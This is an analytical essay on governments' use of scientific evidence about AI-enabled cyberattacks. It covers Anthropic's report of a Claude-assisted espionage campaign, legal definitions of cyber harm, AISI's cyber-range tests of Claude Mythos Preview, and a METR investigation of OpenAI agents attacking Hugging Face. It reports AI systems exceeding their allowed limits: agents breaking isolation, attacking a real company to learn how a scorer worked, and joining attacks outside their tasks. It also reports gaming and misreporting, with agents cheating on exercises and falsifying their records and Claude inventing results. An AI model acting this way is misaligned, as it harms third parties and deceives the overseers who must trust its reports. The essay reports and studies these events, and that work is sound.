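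Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### The dispute over how autonomous it was

Some of the best evidence against calling the attack autonomous comes from Anthropic. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, says the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which people did. The 80–90% figure seems to leave that work out. Klein thought the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI, "but you still need a human operator". The article also describes at least four steps at which a person had to check Claude's output or send Claude back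 to work.

One of outside critics' two main complaints was that nobody could check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the company had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but noted that outsiders still didn't know how often people had intervened or which tasks AI had made faster.

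Critics also complained that the attack was not especially new. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, and Beaumont said that defenders already had ways to detect the techniques. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, sceptics did not think that AI agents automated attacks much better than hacking tools that had existed for decades. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the affair "a marketing stunt".

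These objections cast doubt on the percentage and the word "autonomous" more than on whether the intrusions happened. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make the episode sound important, because it sells AI and recommends it for cyber defence. But it also admitted that spies had fooled its product, and volunteered that some of the product's output was made up. The safest reading is that AI did a large part of the hands-on work and that skilled people prepared and supervised it. The 2026 edition's description, "semi-autonomous", fits that reading.

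### The same attack under three definitions

The exercise tests only the wording of the texts. It doesn't establish whether Anthropic had any legal duty at the time.

| Element | SB 53 | EU's code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who carried it out | Probably fails, because people supervised it | Met, because helping attackers is enough |
| Skills | Met, if "cyberattack" includes spying | Met, because Claude found and exploited flaws |
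| Baseline | Arguable, because the tools were public but Claude operated them | Scaling fits better than lowered barriers |
| Damage | Probably fails, because there is no known loss near $1 billion | No fixed sum, though "large-scale" is arguable |
| Defensive work | No exemption | No exemption |

Under SB 53, a lawyer could argue that a few minutes of human review was not "meaningful" supervision of a system making several requests a second. That argument is probably too weak, because the reviewers decided whether each attack went ahead and had to catch results Claude had made up. The law's provision on models that evade the control of their developer or user doesn't help the lawyer's case either, since Claude was doing what its users asked.

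The more human work the critics find in the attack, the stronger the case that it falls outside California's cyber provision. A developer has conflicting interests, because a highly autonomous attack draws attention to its research, while a supervised one falls outside the provision's definition. Most of the evidence about human supervision in this case came from the developer.

The damage requirement is a second obstacle under SB 53. The law counts intangible property, which could include trade secrets, but a company still has its secrets after someone copies them. A court would have to decide whether the copying was a "loss" and then put a price on it. Spying on a government agency might do serious harm without causing any loss of property that a court could value.

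The EU's definition applies more easily, though not on every point. Anthropic argues that the campaign shows barriers to sophisticated attacks have fallen and less experienced groups could now carry out similar ones, but the group it caught was well resourced and had to build complicated software first. Klein's comparison with a team of ten is better evidence that AI let skilled attackers do more, which the Code also covers.

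The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches. If the intrusions counted as serious breaches, that deadline would have applied to any company that had signed the Code. Mapping the campaign took ten days, so the first report would have been due before Anthropic knew the campaign's full extent. Samwald and colleagues allow for this by letting companies note what they don't yet know and send updates later.

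The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives a different result because it deals with cybersecurity risks to AI systems. In its consultation on the proposed code, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the government said its work did not focus on the cybersecurity risks "that stem from AI".

On the first element, the intrusion mostly falls outside the British code because the attackers used AI to break into other organisations. Only their skill at deceiving Claude might bring it within the code, since the deception could be regarded as an attack on an AI system. The code is not meant to address the uplift Claude gave the attackers or the damage to the 30 targets, and it would not need an exemption for defenders who use AI to test other systems. Britain's network security regulations of 2018 could still apply to a victim that ran an essential service.

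### Stable wording and changing evidence

A drafter could object to this comparison by arguing that law needs stable wording, which a changing assessment can't supply. Companies have to know which rules apply before they spend large sums on training a model. Even Bengio considers a yearly report too slow, so a law tied to it might be out of date for most of the year and then change suddenly. It might also give the Report's mistakes, such as the 77% claim, legal force.

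Under SB 53, when California's Department of Technology reviews who counts as a frontier developer, it must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it. The department must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. A definition of cyber harm that changed with every edition of the Report would fit those standards poorly.

One reply is that a definition's wording can stay the same while the evidence used to apply it changes, as happens under the EU's code. Companies that sign the code must gather current information about each risk and review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must generally update their reports on their most capable models every six months, or sooner if something undermines an earlier assessment. A new finding about AI and hacking could therefore affect a company's decisions within months,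 without anyone redrafting the definition of cyber offence. But companies do most of the updating themselves, so the AI Office has to notice if they ignore inconvenient evidence.

The other reply is that a regulator can revise the definition. California already gives an agency a related power. The Office of Emergency Services may decide that a federal law, regulation or guidance document is a good enough substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules, and it must reverse the decision if the document stops meeting the standard. Legislators could give an agency a similar power over the cyber provision and require it to consider, but not necessarily follow, the Report. Companies would face some uncertainty, but they would have notice of a proposed change and could challenge a bad reading of the evidence.

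Lawmakers wouldn't need to revise all five elements equally often. A new model doesn't change how much damage justifies a legal duty, or the difference between testing a system with its owner's permission and breaking into it. The list of dangerous skills and the baseline for uplift do need regular review. Legislators could avoid frequent revisions to the element on who carries out the attack by covering both supervised and unsupervised attacks, since that wording would have fitted the evidence in January 2025 and would still fit it now.

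## What governments relied on after AI cyber capability jumped in 2026

The February 2026 edition found that nobody had reported an end-to-end autonomous cyberattack. This remained true for about five months. In April, a new AI model took over a simulated company network by itself in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into a real company that nobody had told them to attack.

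Governments made little visible use of the Report's cyber findings in their published responses. In June, the leaders of six cybersecurity and intelligence agencies issued a joint warning that cited no evidence. In July, a new UN scientific panel, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, cited the Report several times but took its main facts about hacking from Anthropic and from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

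### Mythos and the British tests

In February, TechInformed's headline *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* was a fair summary of the new edition. On 7 April, nine weeks after the edition came out, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave access only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI tested it that month.

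AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag puzzles at several levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview solved the expert puzzles 73% of the time, while no model had solved any of them before April 2025.

The second was a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI system tries to take over. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The attacker starts with access to the network. In the freight company example, the gang would already be past the file-sharing server but would still have to reach everything else.

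Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The February edition had described long chains of steps as AI's main weakness. A system that got each step right 90% of the time and couldn't retry would finish all 32 in about 3% of attempts. To finish in 30% of attempts, it would need to get each step right about 96% of the time. Mythos Preview could retry, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much more reliable a model must be to finish even occasionally.

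The January 2025 edition had called for tests of a whole attack in realistic conditions. AISI's range simulates a whole attack, but the conditions are easy. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it the access it needed. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

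A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the range didn't properly test its skill with the industrial ones. In May, a newer version of the model completed the range in three of ten attempts. AISI also recorded six successes in ten attempts on "The Last Ones" that month, up from three. With so few attempts, that rise could be partly luck, but the first successes on "Cooling Tower" are harder to explain by luck.

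AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish unaided, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that this length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks would become nearly six times as long in a year, compared with nearly three times at the earlier rate.

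Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The tests behind the February estimate also limited how much text a model could read and write during a task. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on the ranges, which was 40 times higher. An attacker with money to spend might therefore get more out of a model than the trend suggests.

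### From a simulation to a real company

Three months after the first Mythos tests, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, reconstructed the events of 7 to 13 July in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises. A design mistake made some of the exercises impossible, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automated scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway.

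No person chose the target or directed the attack. According to the February edition, no attack of that kind had yet been reported. Tests of single models would also have missed how the attack happened. METR found that the agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the others.

METR's evidence is better than that about the Chinese espionage campaign Anthropic reported in 2025, because outsiders saw the records. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. But there was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the attackers had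 also falsified their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that it removed nothing important without saying so. METR also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its wording, but it stands by its conclusions. These conditions could have softened the account, but they give little reason to doubt that the attack happened or that agents carried it out.

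The break-in fits poorly into the risk categories in the Report and the laws. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both list loss of control separately from cyberattacks, but this was a case of both. The Report's cyber sections are mainly about people who use AI to attack others. No one did that here, so an official who relied only on those sections would have read mainly about a different kind of attacker.

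### A warning without sources

The first big joint warning from governments came between the Mythos tests and the break-in. The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence. On 22 June 2026, six leaders of their cybersecurity agencies signed a statement, published as NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). (The NSA is the US National Security Agency.)

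They write that frontier models will probably exceed what industry expects and transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They add that assumptions about cyber risk can also become outdated within months.

The full text does not mention the Report or any other report, study, company or AI model. Its level of use is "no citation found" by the standard used for laws and preparatory documents.

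Some claims in the June statement resemble the Report's. The agencies' leaders write that AI lowers barriers for attackers and leaves defenders less time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. The Report's January 2025 edition had already made the first point, and its First Key Update had made the second. But the second point came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief executive, Richard Horne, signed the statement, so the agencies did not need the Report for it.

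They also go further than the Report by writing that AI is increasing the sophistication of threats as well as their speed and scale. The February edition found that AI had mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. The stronger claim may be based on the Mythos tests or on secret intelligence, but readers can't tell which because the statement contains no evidence.

This is understandable, because the statement is a short appeal to company boards, and such appeals seldom have footnotes. The agencies also didn't need to define cyber harm, since the statement places no duties on AI developers. They advise companies to take systems off the internet where possible, install fixes faster, replace old software, restrict access and rehearse for a break-in. They admit that none of this is new. The first two measures would have been enough for the freight company, whose server was exposed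 and unpatched.

The "months, not years" warning is still a problem for the Report, because when the agencies issued it, the newest evidence in the February edition was more than six months old. A minister who believed the agencies would have had reason to look for more recent evidence.

The United States had no nominee on the Report's advisory panel, but it was still willing to warn about AI and hacking alongside its allies. Both the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency signed the June statement.

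### A second scientific panel

Nine days later, the United Nations released the first report by its own scientific panel on AI, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a member from the Philippines. The members took up their posts in February, first met in March and published the report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

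In its press release, the United Nations (2026) calls the result "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The International AI Safety Report had already published two full editions by then, so the claim to be first depends on the words "global" and "opportunities". The two bodies do work differently.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
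|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Writers | Independent experts picked by the chair | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly for three years |
| Role of governments | Nominate people who comment on drafts | Appoint the members, who promise not to take instructions from any government |
| Disagreements | The chair decides | Broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point |
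| Scope in 2026 | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Next full report | No date found | Due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027 |

The UN panel has a stronger claim to speak for the world, because the General Assembly appointed its members, who come from all five of the UN's regional groups. They include people from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda, and two each from China and the United States. The General Assembly confined the panel to non-military subjects, which may limit its work on cyberattacks, because it is unclear whether the panel can cover hacking by a country's armed forces.

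The panel's report covers far more subjects than the Report does, from farming to children's toys, so it has less room for hacking. Its material on hacking is mostly in a box of about two pages on Mythos. There, the panel describes a 27-year-old flaw that an AI model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which processes video. Automated tools had run the faulty part of FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. On CyberGym, where AI agents must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

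These discoveries are better evidence than the 77% figure in the February edition, because nobody had planted the flaws. They come from Anthropic, which had a product to promote, and from Mozilla, which had less reason to exaggerate because the flaws were in its own browser, Firefox.

The panel made a small arithmetic mistake with Mozilla's numbers. It describes a "1,000% surge" in security fixes for Firefox, from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, but the rise was between about 1,300% and 2,000%. The error understates what AI did, unlike the confusion in the February edition, which overstated it.

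The two bodies reach much the same conclusion about attack and defence. The UN panel's members write that the same skill lets defenders repair old flaws and attackers find them, and they do not predict which side will gain. They put more emphasis than the Report on who controls access. A few companies decided which organisations could use the new models to protect themselves, and the panel treats this as a matter for international policy.

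The UN panel's report was out of date almost at once. Governments were due to discuss it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the panel's web page, *Preliminary Report*. On 7 July, OpenAI launched the exercises that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The panel's members had already warned that tests of single agents cannot detect the risks that arise when many agents interact. They published a separate brief on the break-in about ten weeks after it happened.

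### What the UN panel took from the Report

The UN panel's reference list includes the February 2026 edition twice and the First Key Update once. The panel cites the February edition on AI's results in mathematics, the problem that companies know more about their models than governments do, and the "evidence dilemma", which the working group behind California's SB 53 had also quoted.

Only one of the citations supports a claim about cyberattacks. The panel's members write that people might misuse open models, for example to generate sophisticated malware, and they cite the February edition and Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign.

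The box on hacking cites the First Key Update for the risk that AI might help somebody make a biological weapon, but uses none of the Report's cyber findings. It also leaves out AISI's tests of Mythos, which had been public for over a month and would have given readers a government's measurements alongside a company's.

The panel could hardly have taken facts about Mythos from the February edition, which came out before the model existed. But the Report's warnings about misleading tests still applied. The panel could have helped ministers interpret the 83.1% score by explaining that CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, which is easier than breaking into a defended network. Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the panel, so unfamiliarity with the Report can't explain the omission.

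### After the break-in

In the text of his September speech to the UN Security Council, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio describes AI agents that escaped containment, "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" and tried to avoid detection. He says many independent experts have validated these accounts, but he cites neither the Report nor the UN panel's report.

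In the speech, he calls for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents, none of which the Report or the UN panel is allowed to recommend. He also says the agents did things that "would be crimes if committed by a human", which is close to the test in SB 53 and in New York's original RAISE bill. Both were well known by then, but the idea is simple enough that he could have had it independently.

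Four later steps by governments and the UN would be worth checking for citations:

- the European Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic
- California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November
- the Paris Call of 9 November
- UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a global framework on 23 November

A court or regulator dealing with one company is unlikely to rely on the Report, because it needs evidence about what that company's systems did and what its staff knew. The February edition contains no evidence about events in July 2026. At most, a lawyer could cite it to argue that a company should have foreseen the danger, but the company could respond by quoting the finding that AI systems "cannot yet" carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

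General science is more useful in a declaration, but Guterres had the UN panel's work to draw on. At its launch, he told reporters that the scientific data were now available and that leaders could no longer claim otherwise, according to Mila. If he cites a scientific body to support a UN framework, the natural choice is one that the General Assembly created.

| Document | Date | Evidence cited on cyberattacks | Use of the Report |
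|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes statement | 22 June 2026 | None | No citation found |
| UN panel's preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | Mainly Anthropic and Mozilla | Cited once on malware from open models; not graded, as it is a scientific assessment |
| Bengio's speech to the Security Council | 23 September 2026 | Unnamed independent experts | Not named; not graded, as it is a speech |
| Commission inquiries, California lawsuit, Paris Call, Guterres's call | Second half of 2026 | Not covered | Not graded |

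### Whether faster bodies have displaced the Report

One explanation for this record is that national institutes and intelligence agencies, which work faster, have taken over the Report's role. Planning for the February 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues began a year before publication. AISI tested Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement and revised its estimate of AI's progress twice in about six months.

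Government institutes also have access to more evidence. AISI, for example, could test a model that the public could not use. The International AI Safety Report relies on published results, and by the time a result is published, a government with its own institute may already have acted on it.

Governments made little use of the Report's cyber findings before April 2026, so other sources had little to displace. The clearest official uses until then were two Californian documents, and neither seems to have shaped the wording of the law. The EU's drafters dropped their only reference to the series in 2025, before Mythos existed. This neglect began before speed mattered so much, so speed can't explain it.

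The 2026 documents also don't show governments citing AISI instead of the International AI Safety Report. The Five Eyes statement names no institute, and the UN panel's box on hacking relies on companies. A British official may well have had AISI's results available while working on the June statement, but nothing in the published text shows this. The documents show officials relying on their own authority, which leaves the public with less to check than a citation of AISI or the Report would.

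AISI's work is also a poor substitute for some of what the Report does. AISI describes its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as mainly a summary of its own tests, not a full review of the research. A cyber range can show that a model is able to take over a network, but not how many criminals have tried this or whether hospitals are installing fixes any faster. Answering those questions requires comparing companies' reports, police data and academic studies, as the Report does.

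The Report and AISI are also connected, which weakens the idea that one has displaced the other. AISI staff help to run the Report, and the Report could include the Mythos results in its next edition or a Key Update.

### Countries without an institute

The other explanation is that the Report matters most to governments that have no such bodies, so its influence would appear mainly outside documents from London and Washington. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

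An official in one of those countries can read AISI's results for free, but would have trouble judging how they fit with an AI company's claims or a security firm's statistics. The Report's explanation of what different tests can and can't show would help, and it is less outdated than the test scores.

Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a discussion in which digital ministers and experts, including Bengio, considered the findings of the newly released Report. They asked how to turn scientific evidence into practical tools and regulations, and one speaker raised the use of AI for both attack and defence in cybersecurity. The discussion suggests some interest among ministers, but it was not lawmaking, and it took place before the Mythos tests.

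On 1 June, eight weeks after Mythos was announced, Australia's industry department revised its web page promoting the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues. But three weeks later, the head of the Australian Cyber Security Centre signed the Five Eyes statement, which gives urgent advice without mentioning the Report. Australia has an intelligence agency and a new AI Safety Institute, however, so this argument is not about countries like it.

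The UN panel is probably a more serious rival to the Report than AISI is. It offers every government a free scientific assessment, with an executive summary in all six official UN languages, and its members include people from countries with almost no AI industry. A diplomat from a small state may find it easier to cite a body created by the General Assembly than a report commissioned by Britain. On cyberattacks, the Report is still more useful, because its seven pages explain how attacks work and how uncertain the evidence is, while the UN panel's two-page box mostly does not. But those pages contain a finding on autonomy that is no longer true, and governments without their own experts are the least likely to notice.

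Kenya and Rwanda would be good places to test the argument, since both nominate members to the Report's advisory panel. A bill or impact assessment there that cited the February edition's findings on cyberattacks would be much stronger evidence than anything on an Australian website.
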